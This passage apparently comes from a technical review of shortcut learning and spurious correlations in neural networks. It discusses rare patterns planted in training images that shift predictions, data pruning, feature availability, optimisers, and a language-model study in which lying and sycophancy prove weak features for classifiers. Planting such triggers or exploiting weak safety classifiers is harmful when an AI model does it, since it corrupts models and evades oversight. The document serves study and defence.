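Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Across all the networks it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem.

Reliance keeps growing as the pattern becomes more common. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports training a small convolutional network from scratch on each of 17 versions of a training set, with a patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures. As that share rose, accuracy fell both on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. The drop on dogs without the patch suggests that the network was also learning the patch in place of some of what it would otherwise have learned about dogs.

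A rare pattern can also reveal what was in the training data. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a network was trained on a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The network then gave his name a higher probability for anyone photographed against pink, so an outsider could infer that the photograph was in the training set by testing pink backgrounds. In their own test, Yang and colleagues used a second model to predict from a network's outputs whether the network had trained on a given image. When few training images had the pattern, the second model was generally more accurate on those images than on others, even in some cases where the pattern had not lowered the network's test accuracy.

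### Rare contexts in real photographs

Added patterns are artificial, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and by context, such as autumn or grass. They removed every training image with a given context, then added back a few images of just one kind of object in that context. For instance, they added back only aeroplanes in autumn, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, and counted how many other objects in autumn it labelled as aeroplanes.

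Adding ten images produced a significant increase in five of nine trials. Adding 100 images did so in every trial where the context was dim light or grass. The paper describes 100 images as less than 0.2% of the training data, but that is their share of the full collection of 55,838. Only 70% of the collection was used for training, so the share was at least 0.26%. Adding 100 images also enlarges one of sixty classes by roughly 15%, which could by itself make the network choose that class a little more often. This objection applies less to the results with ten images.

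### Why a network learns a feature it does not need

At the start of training, every sample has a large influence on the weights. The few samples with the pattern all change its weight in the same direction. If the other samples have nothing in those pixels, they don't affect that weight, so it grows until the network fits the samples with the pattern by other means and those samples lose their influence.

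Yang and colleagues analyse a simpler case, linear regression on labels of +1 and −1 with a squared loss. The core feature is a signal of size 1 in either direction, plus noise with standard deviation σ. The pattern appears in a small share q of all samples, always with the label +1. Let R be the pattern's squared size divided by the variance of the noise in the same part of the input. If q is small, adding the pattern to a new sample raises the model's output by approximately

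[σ²/(1 + σ²)] × [qR/(1 + qR)].

This approximation comes from the equations in their proof. The theorem as printed has the pattern's size in two places where those equations have the size of the core signal.

The second factor depends on how rare the pattern is and reaches half its maximum when q = 1/R. If R is 10,000, that is 0.01% of the data, or 6 images in 60,000. The paper calls this a phase transition between no examples and a few, but the formula describes a steep, continuous rise. The rise becomes a true jump only if there is no penalty on the weights and the part of the input containing the pattern otherwise never varies, like the corner of a digit image that is always black.

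The first factor is the part of the target that the core feature does not fit. With a noisy core feature, the model's average output for a positive sample without the pattern is 1/(1 + σ²) instead of the target of 1, and the pattern can add at most the difference. Without noise, the difference is zero, so the pattern gets no weight. The table shows the results when the pattern is rare but q is still well above 1/R.

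| Core noise, σ | Accuracy on ordinary samples | Accuracy on negative samples with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.7 | 92.3% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The core feature differs between cases only in its noise, so the model relies more on the rare pattern when the core feature is noisier. Yang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the analysis extends to neural networks, but it shows why a feature that is unnecessary for almost every sample can still slightly lower the loss.

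### Weight decay, noise and deleting the examples

In the linear model, a penalty on squared weights (weight decay) acts like extra noise in every part of the input. With σ = 0.5, R = 10,000 and a pattern of size 1 that appears in q = 0.01% of samples, the pattern raises the output by 0.1 if there is no penalty. A penalty of strength 0.01 cuts this to 0.002, while the response to the core signal falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. If the pattern appears in 1% of samples, the same penalty only halves its effect. Weight decay therefore works best against features that are both rare and clear.

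Yang and colleagues found that suitable amounts of weight decay, or of random noise added to the training inputs, lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither method removed the correlation completely. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, could not reduce the correlation without lowering accuracy. The choice of optimiser made little difference, though models trained with Adam were slightly more susceptible than those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

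Deleting the spurious examples after training did not help either. Yang and colleagues trained networks with the strongest noise pattern, then trained them for another 70 passes without the images that contained it, but the spurious scores stayed about the same. A method that estimates how the weights would differ without those images also failed. By then the network already fitted the remaining images, so further training on them changed it little. This may also be why Zhang and colleagues' extra automobile pictures without the square had no special effect.

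### The difficulty of the samples that carry the feature

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, ask whether it matters which samples have the rare feature. They estimate the difficulty of each sample with a score from earlier work,

difficulty = ‖p − y‖,

where p is the list of class probabilities that a network gives the sample early in training, and y has 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score is 0 for a confident correct answer and √2 ≈ 1.41 for a confident wrong one.

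In their main experiment, they trained a ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 and computed these scores after the tenth pass. They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images of one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. At test time, they drew the same line on every image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

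Almost none of the test images switched predicted class when the line was on the 100 easiest images, but almost all of them did when it was on the 100 hardest. Widening the line made little difference when it was on the easiest images. In further runs with groups of intermediate difficulty, reliance on the line grew more than proportionally with difficulty.

The network's reliance on the line also changed differently during training. When the line was on easy images, the network relied on it in the first half of training and then stopped. When the line was on hard images, reliance stayed the same or increased. Gradient starvation would explain this. If the core feature gives an easy image log-odds of 5 for the correct label and a hard image only 0.5, the hard image has about 56 times as much influence on the weights. A hard image that contains the line therefore keeps strengthening the line's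 weight.

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that samples with easy core features do not contribute to spurious correlations. Their own experiment with text suggests a weaker claim. They removed every MultiNLI sentence pair that contained a negation word, then added "never" to the end of 100 pairs labelled as contradictions, 0.05% of the 191,504 training pairs. They then fine-tuned a pretrained BERT and measured its accuracy on pairs that also ended in "never" but had other labels.

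| Training pairs ending in "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

The easy pairs still cost 12 points. They are much less harmful than the hard ones, but not harmless.

### Whether the two studies agree

Three random images were enough in one study, while 100 easy images had almost no effect in the other. An extension of the linear example from the previous section shows how these results could both be true. Suppose the core feature gives every ordinary sample a margin of 1, and k unusual training samples contain the pattern. The core feature contributes a margin of only h on these samples, so the model has to make up the other 1 − h, either by using the pattern or by memorising each sample through its private noise.

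If the pattern and the noise are equally large, the model with the smallest squared weights gets a share k/(k + 1) of the missing margin from the pattern. This share grows with k because a single weight on the pattern raises the margin of all k samples that carry it. The table shows the margin that remains after adding the pattern to a new, ordinary sample of the other class. The prediction is wrong if this margin is negative.

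| Training samples with the pattern | Core fits them fully (h = 1) | Core says nothing (h = 0) | Core points to the wrong class (h = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.98 |

A single sample can halve the margin, which would raise the probability of the wrong class without changing the prediction. In this example, the pattern changes predictions on ordinary samples only if it occurs in samples where the core feature is misleading. The hardest 2% of a class in CIFAR-10 may well include ambiguous or mislabelled pictures of this kind. Adding the pattern to 100 samples that the core feature already fits has no effect, however many ordinary samples there are.

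Yang and colleagues chose their images at random, so 100 images would include about ten from the hardest tenth of the class, and ten would include about one. This is consistent with accuracy starting to fall between 10 and 100 examples. It doesn't fully explain the rise after three, because three random images include none from the hardest tenth 73% of the time. The size of the pattern probably explains much of the rest. A one-pixel line through a CIFAR-10 image of average brightness has a size of roughly 3, compared with 23 for the strongest noise. When the pattern is much larger than the private noise, it supplies nearly all of the missing margin, even if k is 1.

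So the studies are compatible. Mulchandani and Kim varied the width of the line and the difficulty of the images, but they counted only changed predictions. Yang and colleagues did not vary difficulty. An experiment that put the noise patterns on easy and hard images, and recorded both probabilities and predictions, would settle most of the remaining questions.

### Removing the few samples that matter

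If a few hard samples cause most of the reliance on a spurious feature, deleting them should prevent it. Mulchandani and Kim tested this on celebrity photographs labelled by gender, in which some of the men and none of the women wore glasses. A model that relies on glasses makes errors on women who wear them. They ranked the training images of men with glasses by difficulty and retrained a pretrained ResNet-50 with some of those images removed.

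Removing the hardest 10% of the training images of men with glasses significantly raised accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% did not. The second result could mean that a few examples are enough for the model to learn the spurious feature, whichever they are. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the hardest 10% raised accuracy even though 90% of the men with glasses stayed in the training set. It is unclear how many images the remaining 3% were, because the paper gives the share of men with glasses as 10% in one place but its appendix lists 2,500 out of 5,000. If the class had 5,000 images in both cases, that is about 15 or about 75 images.

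This test required knowing who wore glasses. Mulchandani and Kim also pruned without that information, by removing the hardest images of each class. This worked on the celebrity photographs, where they report little loss of overall accuracy, and on 15 ImageNet classes where networks confuse dog sleds with skis because both appear with snow, trees and people. *Better than Balancing* supports the same idea with a different method, which estimates how much each training example contributes to reliance on the spurious feature. It reports that removing the worst ones efficiently reduces the final classifier's bias.

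Pruning the hardest samples is the wrong remedy when the spurious feature is common. A strong, common feature makes every sample that contains it look easy, so the hardest samples are mostly those that lack it or conflict with it, and the model learns the core feature from these samples. Fazla and Hashemi prove a version of this for linearised networks. When the spurious feature dominates early in training, the expected loss is below ln 2 on samples that agree with it and above ln 2 on samples that conflict with it, regardless of how hard the core feature is. On Waterbirds, a bird's difficulty score changed considerably when they removed the background.

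Their alternative computes two scores for each sample. They first train a network that gives extra weight to samples it already fits, so that it learns mostly the spurious feature. They then train a second network whose output is added to the first's log-probabilities, so that it learns what the first missed. The scores are the sample's accumulated losses under the two networks, and each measures the difficulty of one feature. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) warn more generally in *DROP* that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

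When a spurious feature is common, Mulchandani and Kim use labels to identify the samples that contain it, then prune the hardest of those samples. The table uses their reported figures to compare this approach with methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
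| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| Pruning | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

The paper describes its results as state of the art, but group DRO does better on MultiNLI's worst group, and pruning's lead over last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is about the size of the standard deviations. Pruning also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 5 points. Part of the worst-group gain on Waterbirds may come from class balance, since the pruning continued until both classes had the same number of images.

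Someone who doesn't know what the spurious feature is may also not know whether it is rare or common, and the two cases call for opposite treatment. In one pair of CIFAR-10 experiments, a strong line caused 58% of the test images to change class, and most of the training images with the line fell in the easier half. A weaker line changed the class of 13.76%, and the images with it were spread evenly across all levels of difficulty. A difficulty ranking therefore doesn't reveal the weaker line, even though that line still does harm.

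### Pretrained models and agents

Pretraining did not prevent networks from learning rare features in these studies. The networks for NICO++ and the celebrity photographs were pretrained on ImageNet, and BERT on a large body of text, yet 100 sentence pairs were enough to reduce BERT's worst-group accuracy to about 1%. Pretraining probably reduces the number of samples on which the core feature is hard, but it cannot supply counterexamples if the fine-tuning data contain none. In BERT's fine-tuning data, every pair containing "never" had the same label.

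*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search the web or run code. The experimenters placed an arbitrary cue in the factual training questions, for which searching is useful, then tested the agents on mathematics problems containing the same cue. The measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 on one set of problems and 19.9 on another when the cue was a made-up web-index tag. The experimenters also placed code-related cues in the mathematics training problems and tested the agents on factual questions. Code use barely changed on one set of questions and rose by at most 3.8 on another.

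The imbalance between the groups was the same in both cases, but accuracy on the factual questions improved steadily during training while accuracy on the mathematics stayed nearly flat. *Spurious Tool Use* suggests that the agent was mainly learning the search task. If so, difficulty may have the opposite effect here from what Mulchandani and Kim found. In supervised training, a sample that the network gets wrong changes the weights most, because the label supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a problem that the agent fails every time produces no successful attempt to reinforce, so the agent has little to associate with a cue attached to that problem.

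## What decides which feature a network prefers

Yang and colleagues' networks needed fewer images to learn large patterns than small ones, although a larger pattern does not have a simpler decision rule. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define a feature's availability as everything except its predictivity that makes a network more likely to use it. They built datasets in which they could vary availability and predictivity separately.

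### Two equally simple features

Each sample in the main dataset has two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of μ when the label is +1 or −μ when it is −1. The best guess at the label from one number alone is that number's sign, which is correct 90% of the time when μ is 1.28 (a predictivity of 0.9) and 85% of the time when μ is 1.04.

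The network's input is a list of 100 values,

x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and a_s and a_c are amplifications. Raising a_s makes the shortcut larger in the input without changing its predictivity. Both features need only one cut, so they are equally simple if we count linear pieces, as Shah and colleagues do.

Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 samples, with the core feature's predictivity fixed at 0.9, and tested them on 900 points that evenly cover all combinations of the two numbers. Their reliance score equals the share of conflicting points that a network labels by the shortcut, minus the share it labels by the core feature. Even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut to some extent, so they subtract that classifier's score and call the difference the shortcut bias.

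When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, the bias toward the shortcut was positive even when the shortcut was less predictive. This happened, for example, when the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85, the other feature's was 0.9, and the shortcut was 64 times as large. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity.

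A positive bias means only that a network uses the shortcut more than the best classifier does, not that it follows the shortcut on most conflicting points. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the best classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s and follows the shortcut on about 16% of the conflicting points, which is a reliance score of −0.67. A network's bias must therefore exceed 0.67 before it follows the shortcut on most of them. The paper's example network has a bias of 0.53. In this setting, a network with that bias would follow the shortcut on about 43% of the conflicting points, far more than the best classifier but still less than half.

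Hermann and colleagues also varied how deeply a feature is buried in the input, by passing the feature through more or fewer layers of a random network. When two features had the same amplification, networks preferred the less deeply buried one. Depth is closer than amplification to the usual meaning of simplicity, since a network has to undo more steps to recover a more deeply buried feature.

### Why linear models are less biased

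Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias, as did networks with a nonlinear activation function compared with linear networks. Linear models were nearly unbiased. If the shortcut doubles in size, a linear model can halve the weight on it and make exactly the same predictions. So when no model can fit every sample, as with these overlapping bell curves, training to convergence leads to the same predictions whatever the sizes of the features. Size does affect the predictions when a model can fit every sample and training favours small weights, as in the earlier linear example, because a larger feature then needs less weight.

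For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive a condition for which feature's size matters more to the output. With the usual activation function, max(0, z), it is the shortcut's when

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c.

At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut would need to be only about 1.24 times as large as the core feature for the network to prefer it. But the derivation is based on how the network's output changes when the experimenter rescales a feature, and the two features first differ in the ninth derivative. It therefore gives the direction of the effect but very little information about its size. The corresponding theorem for linear networks is even less informative, because under the approximation such a network has only one possible output, up to a constant factor.

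### Size in images

In images, a feature can be larger because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and used the colour of each shape as a feature. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch preferred the larger shape when both were equally predictive. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them, which may be one reason networks use backgrounds so readily.

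They then trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background agreed with the label. As agreement rose, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when they enlarged the bird, or when they deleted patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise to it.

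These edits change availability less cleanly than multiplying a number by 64 does. Removing colour or fine detail from a background may make it harder to recognise as land or water, which lowers its predictivity as well as its availability. Enlarging the bird also makes the core feature clearer. The photographs support the conclusion that availability matters, but the experiment with circles and squares isolates its effect better.

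### The first step of training

A small linear model shows how a feature's size and its presence rate combine. Let the core coordinate x_c be β_c y in every sample, where the label y is +1 or −1. The spurious coordinate x_s is β_s y in a share p of the samples and 0 in the rest. The model's score is f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s, and both weights start at zero.

At zero, the model gives even odds on every sample, so each sample has an influence of 1/2. Under cross-entropy loss, the first gradient step changes the weights in proportion to

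½ × average of y x_c = ½β_c for the core feature, and

½ × average of y x_s = ½pβ_s for the spurious one.

The pull on each weight is thus proportional to the feature's size times its correlation with the label, if correlation here means the average product of the feature's sign and the label. The spurious weight leads when

pβ_s > β_c.

If the spurious feature is twice as large as the core feature, it has the stronger pull whenever it appears in more than half of the samples. Reducing the share of samples that contain it from 100% to 90% weakens its pull by only a tenth, which will rarely change the order in which a model learns the two features.

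If the spurious feature is present in every sample but matches the label in only a fraction α of them, the average product is 2α − 1 instead of p. The condition becomes β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, so the spurious weight is larger when the feature matches the label in more than 75% of samples.

Fazla and Hashemi prove a condition of the same form for linearised networks, but their β has a different meaning because their condition concerns the output. A feature's effect on the output is its weight multiplied by its size, and after one step the weight is itself proportional to the size. In a linear model, their β is therefore the square of the size. The thresholds below are for a spurious feature twice as large as the core one.

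| The spurious feature leads in | Absent from the other samples | Conflicting in the other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | p > 0.5 | α > 0.75 |
| Effect on the output | p > 0.25 | α > 0.625 |

Fazla and Hashemi overlook this difference and use the plain sizes when they check their condition on a linear model. With sizes of 2 and 1 and 70% agreement, the plain sizes predict that the core feature leads. But after the first step the spurious feature has the larger effect on the output, and the loss on conflicting samples rises at first. They report that the model's behaviour changed where the plain-size condition predicts, which is hard to reconcile with their own theorem.

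In a more general version of the model, each sample has its own core and spurious feature strengths. The network can then classify a conflicting sample correctly from the start of training if that sample's core feature is unusually strong, even while the spurious feature dominates on the other samples.

### Why an early lead need not last

Fazla and Hashemi prove only that the spurious feature dominates for some period at the start, with no lower limit on its length. The linear model shows how much that length can vary. With sizes of 2 and 1 again, the average product is 0.9 both in a dataset where 10% of samples lack the spurious feature and in one where the feature conflicts with the label in 5% of samples. The first step is therefore identical in both, and the gradient on the spurious weight is 1.8 times the gradient on the core weight.

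We then run full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. With conflicting samples, the spurious feature's contribution to the score peaks at log-odds of about 2 after roughly 100 steps and then shrinks. The core feature outweighs it after about 220 steps, and the model then classifies every sample correctly. With samples that lack the spurious feature instead, the spurious weight never decreases. The core feature still outweighs the spurious one eventually, because these samples keep increasing the core weight, but this takes about 14,000 steps.

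The delay affects new samples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. After 1,000 training steps, the first model classifies these samples correctly, while the second gets all of them wrong. The delay does not affect samples that merely lack the feature, which the second model gets right after one step.

The core feature can overtake the spurious one here because the model cannot memorise the leftover samples. The first step determines which feature leads initially, but whether it stays ahead depends on the leftover samples.

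### How the preference depends on the architecture

A feature that one kind of network learns easily may be hard for another. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compares multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) with small transformers. Every feature in these experiments is a k-parity. Its value is whether a hidden half of the bits in a d-bit string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The network has to find out which bits count, so a longer string makes the feature less available. Paren controls predictivity separately by making the feature point to the wrong label in a chosen share of samples.

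When the data contained a single feature, the transformers were more robust to wrong labels, while the perceptrons handled long strings better. The perceptrons improved steadily with more data. They reliably learned noiseless features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 samples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. When the labels were noisy, however, they often memorised the training set.

The transformers sometimes did worse with more data. The table shows their accuracy on an 18-bit feature that is never wrong, with training samples before the slash and new samples after it.

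| Training samples | 10,000 steps for every dataset | Steps in proportion to the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

(Both columns use 10,000 steps for 8,000 samples, so the difference of about 5 points on new samples in that row shows how much results vary between runs.)

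With 2,400 samples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training data. With 80,000 samples and the same number of steps, it could not even fit the data, but it reached perfect accuracy with ten times as many steps. A network that has not learned a feature may therefore just need longer training. Paren suggests that a transformer finds the relevant bits through its attention mechanism, and that varied data makes the signal for finding them noisier, but did not test this.

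Other experiments put several features into one dataset. In the first, five weak features each predicted the label 60% of the time and one strong feature predicted it every time. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote among the five is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 samples, perceptrons and transformers both reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training data, but they struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits. They must have memorised many of the samples that the weak features could not fit, as Shah and colleagues' networks did. When Paren supplied new samples at every step, which made memorising impossible, the perceptrons improved and the transformers often got worse.

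In the second, one 8-bit feature agreed with the label in 85% of samples, and the other varied in length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 samples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case, although the longest feature tested had only 12 bits.

Paren's hardest dataset comes closest to having a simple feature that is present in only some samples. Of its five features, the less available ones are more predictive, and in part of the dataset the more available ones carry no information about the label. No network came close to 100% accuracy on new samples, although the most predictive features were present in the data. Trained on 8,000 samples, a small transformer reached about 78%, far above the best perceptron, but the perceptrons overtook the transformers with more data.

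The transformers differed from the other networks in more than architecture. They had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, a lower learning rate and more regularisation. Paren chose the sizes so that some of the features would be hard to learn and others easy for both kinds of network. The results are good evidence that availability depends on the network as well as the feature, but weaker evidence about which part of a transformer is responsible.

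### How it depends on the optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also alter which feature a network prefers. Yang and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser made little difference to how networks learned rare patterns, but they did not test Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have begun to use for language models. When a gradient step updates a weight matrix, some components of the update's singular value decomposition are much larger than others. Muon makes them all about the same size, so a large feature loses most of its early advantage.

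*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) first shows the effect in a two-layer linear network. Ordinary gradient descent learns the features one at a time, and a feature of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all the features at once and at the same speed. Each takes a time proportional to √s, so the weaker ones finish first. If the strengths are 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the strong feature in a quarter of the time it needs for the weak one, while the simplified Muon takes twice as long to learn the strong feature as the weak one.

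They then trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, adding to every training image one bright pixel whose position indicated the label. On test images where the pixel indicated a different digit, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) more often predicted the digit shown, and the one trained with Muon more often predicted the digit the pixel indicated. The digit shown was the dominant feature here, so a bias towards the dominant feature helped SGD.

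Dragutinović and colleagues next varied the pixel's brightness and recorded each network's best accuracy on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. Once the pixel is bright enough to dominate, SGD concentrates on it, while Muon also learns the digit. An optimiser that learns features more evenly can therefore increase or reduce reliance on a spurious feature, depending on how strong that feature is.

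The comparison uses the moment in training when each network did best on images without the pixel. Someone unaware of the pixel would have no such images for choosing that moment, so the scores are better than either optimiser would achieve in practice. Every training image has the pixel, so the experiment also doesn't test whether Muon would make better use of leftover samples. Learning the core feature sooner might leave Muon less to memorise, but it might equally learn the details unique to each sample sooner.

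In another of their experiments, learning everything at once made a network generalise worse. A linear network had to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all of which shared one underlying mapping, and it saw only some of the pairings in training. When trained with SGD, it found the shared mapping and handled the unseen pairings. The simplified Muon reached an equally low training loss, but the network memorised each pairing separately and failed on the unseen ones.

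### Feature strength in language models

The experiments above compare a few features that the experimenters designed. A study from August 2026 compared 37 features of written text, two at a time, such as the language of a passage, whether it contains code, whether it is in capital letters, and whether it makes false claims. In one test, the researcher trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. If the classifier groups Spanish prose with Spanish code, it has learned to recognise the language. If it groups Spanish prose with English prose, it has learned to recognise code.

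The features gave 663 usable pairs. The researcher ran each pair in both directions (the other direction here would be English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, either fine-tuning the whole model to give the label or fitting a linear probe to its activations, averaged over the passage.

The result of a contest is the average log-odds by which the classifier prefers one feature on the two held-out combinations. The researcher then gave each feature a single strength, much like a chess rating, so that

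expected result of A against B = strength of A − strength of B.

To test the ratings, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the ratings to the remaining pairs, and predicted the missing result. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When feature A beat feature B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time under fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

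The strongest features included the passage's language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits throughout. Among the weakest were lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI. People may want a safety classifier to detect these weak features, but exaggerating them did not help much. When lying competed with emotional tone, the network gave a flat-toned passage about ocean tides odds of about 270 to 1 for the unemotional class, even though every sentence in it was false.

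For the probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature works so well. Let **a** be the change in the average activations when feature A is present, and **b** the change for feature B. The two training classes differ by **a** + **b**, so a simple probe measures activations along that direction. A held-out passage that has A but not B lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint, and its score is

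(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2.

The terms that mix the two features cancel, so the probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. A feature's strength is its squared size inside the model. In the first step of the linear model, a feature's effect on the output also depends on its squared size. The measured changes in activations predicted the probe strengths well.

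They predicted the fine-tuning strengths much less well. For example, a random string of characters inserted once was stronger under fine-tuning than its effect on the average activations would suggest. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.63. Giving each feature a single strength also doesn't fully predict which one a model will learn in fine-tuning. When the classes were confident, happy text and hesitant, sad text, the model learned mood. When the researcher swapped the moods, making the classes confident, sad text and hesitant, happy text, it learned confidence, even though the same two features were competing.

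Naming the intended feature in the prompt and telling the model to ignore everything else often changed which feature the classifier used. Under fine-tuning, the classifier moved towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, although its reliance on some of the strongest features fell. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, the instruction worked even when the named feature was lying. Which feature the probes used hardly changed, because the instruction barely affected the activations on the passage itself.

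The researcher designed the experiments, but an automated research system did much of the work on them, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The researcher's biggest concern, though, is that one language model wrote most of the passages and another checked them, with only spot checks by a person. According to the write-up, the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right, but it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

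In all the main experiments, the two features agree perfectly in the training data, so the results do not cover features that are present in only some samples. A feature that wins at a correlation of 1 might lose once some samples lack it. In a side experiment, the researcher added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature and found that their number mattered more than their share of the data, as the linear example and the compression account predict. In a second side experiment, the training data included one of the two held-out combinations, again labelled by the weaker feature. The classifier then got the remaining combination right in 69% of cases, but systematically failed when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7. Both experiments use samples in which the features conflict, not samples that lack the stronger feature.

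### Whether simplicity explains these preferences

Paren lists several ways researchers have defined a "simple" feature. Some call a feature simple if it needs few linear pieces, parameters or input directions, or if it has a short description. Others call it simple if it varies slowly across the inputs, or if a probe can decode it before training. According to Paren, these measures should agree in most cases, because each reflects how much information it takes to describe the feature.

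Definitions of simplicity based on the decision rule don't explain why networks prefer amplified features, because a brighter pixel or a larger circle needs the same rule as a fainter or smaller one. Calling the amplified feature "simpler" would only restate that networks prefer it. Availability has the same weakness, since Hermann and colleagues define it partly by its effect on what networks use. It explains a preference only when researchers can measure it without first training the network on both features.

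Some measures pass that test. The number of linear pieces correctly predicted which feature the network would prefer in all of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets. The length of a parity predicts which features will be hard for a given kind of network to learn, though not how two kinds of network compare. The change in a language model's activations predicts which feature a probe will follow. A chess-style rating is different because the researcher computes it from the results of other contests between features. It summarizes those results well, and it could have failed to if feature A had beaten B, B had beaten C, and C had beaten A, but it does not explain why leetspeak is stronger than lying.

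The strength of a feature's gradient signal early in training accounts for more of these cases than the number of pieces or bits in its rule. The signal is strong for features that are large or present in most samples. It is weak for a slab feature, whose early gradients nearly cancel in Shah and colleagues' proof, and for a parity, because each single bit is uncorrelated with the label. In these examples, a complicated rule slows learning in the same way as a small size or a low presence rate, by leaving little signal in the early gradients. A short rule is therefore one of several causes of a strong early signal.

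But the early pull cannot fully explain which feature a network prefers either. Muon changes the preference by rescaling the same gradients, and the linear model's preference reverses later in training. The prompts that name a feature are the hardest to explain from the data alone, because they change which feature the model learns without changing the passages or their labels.
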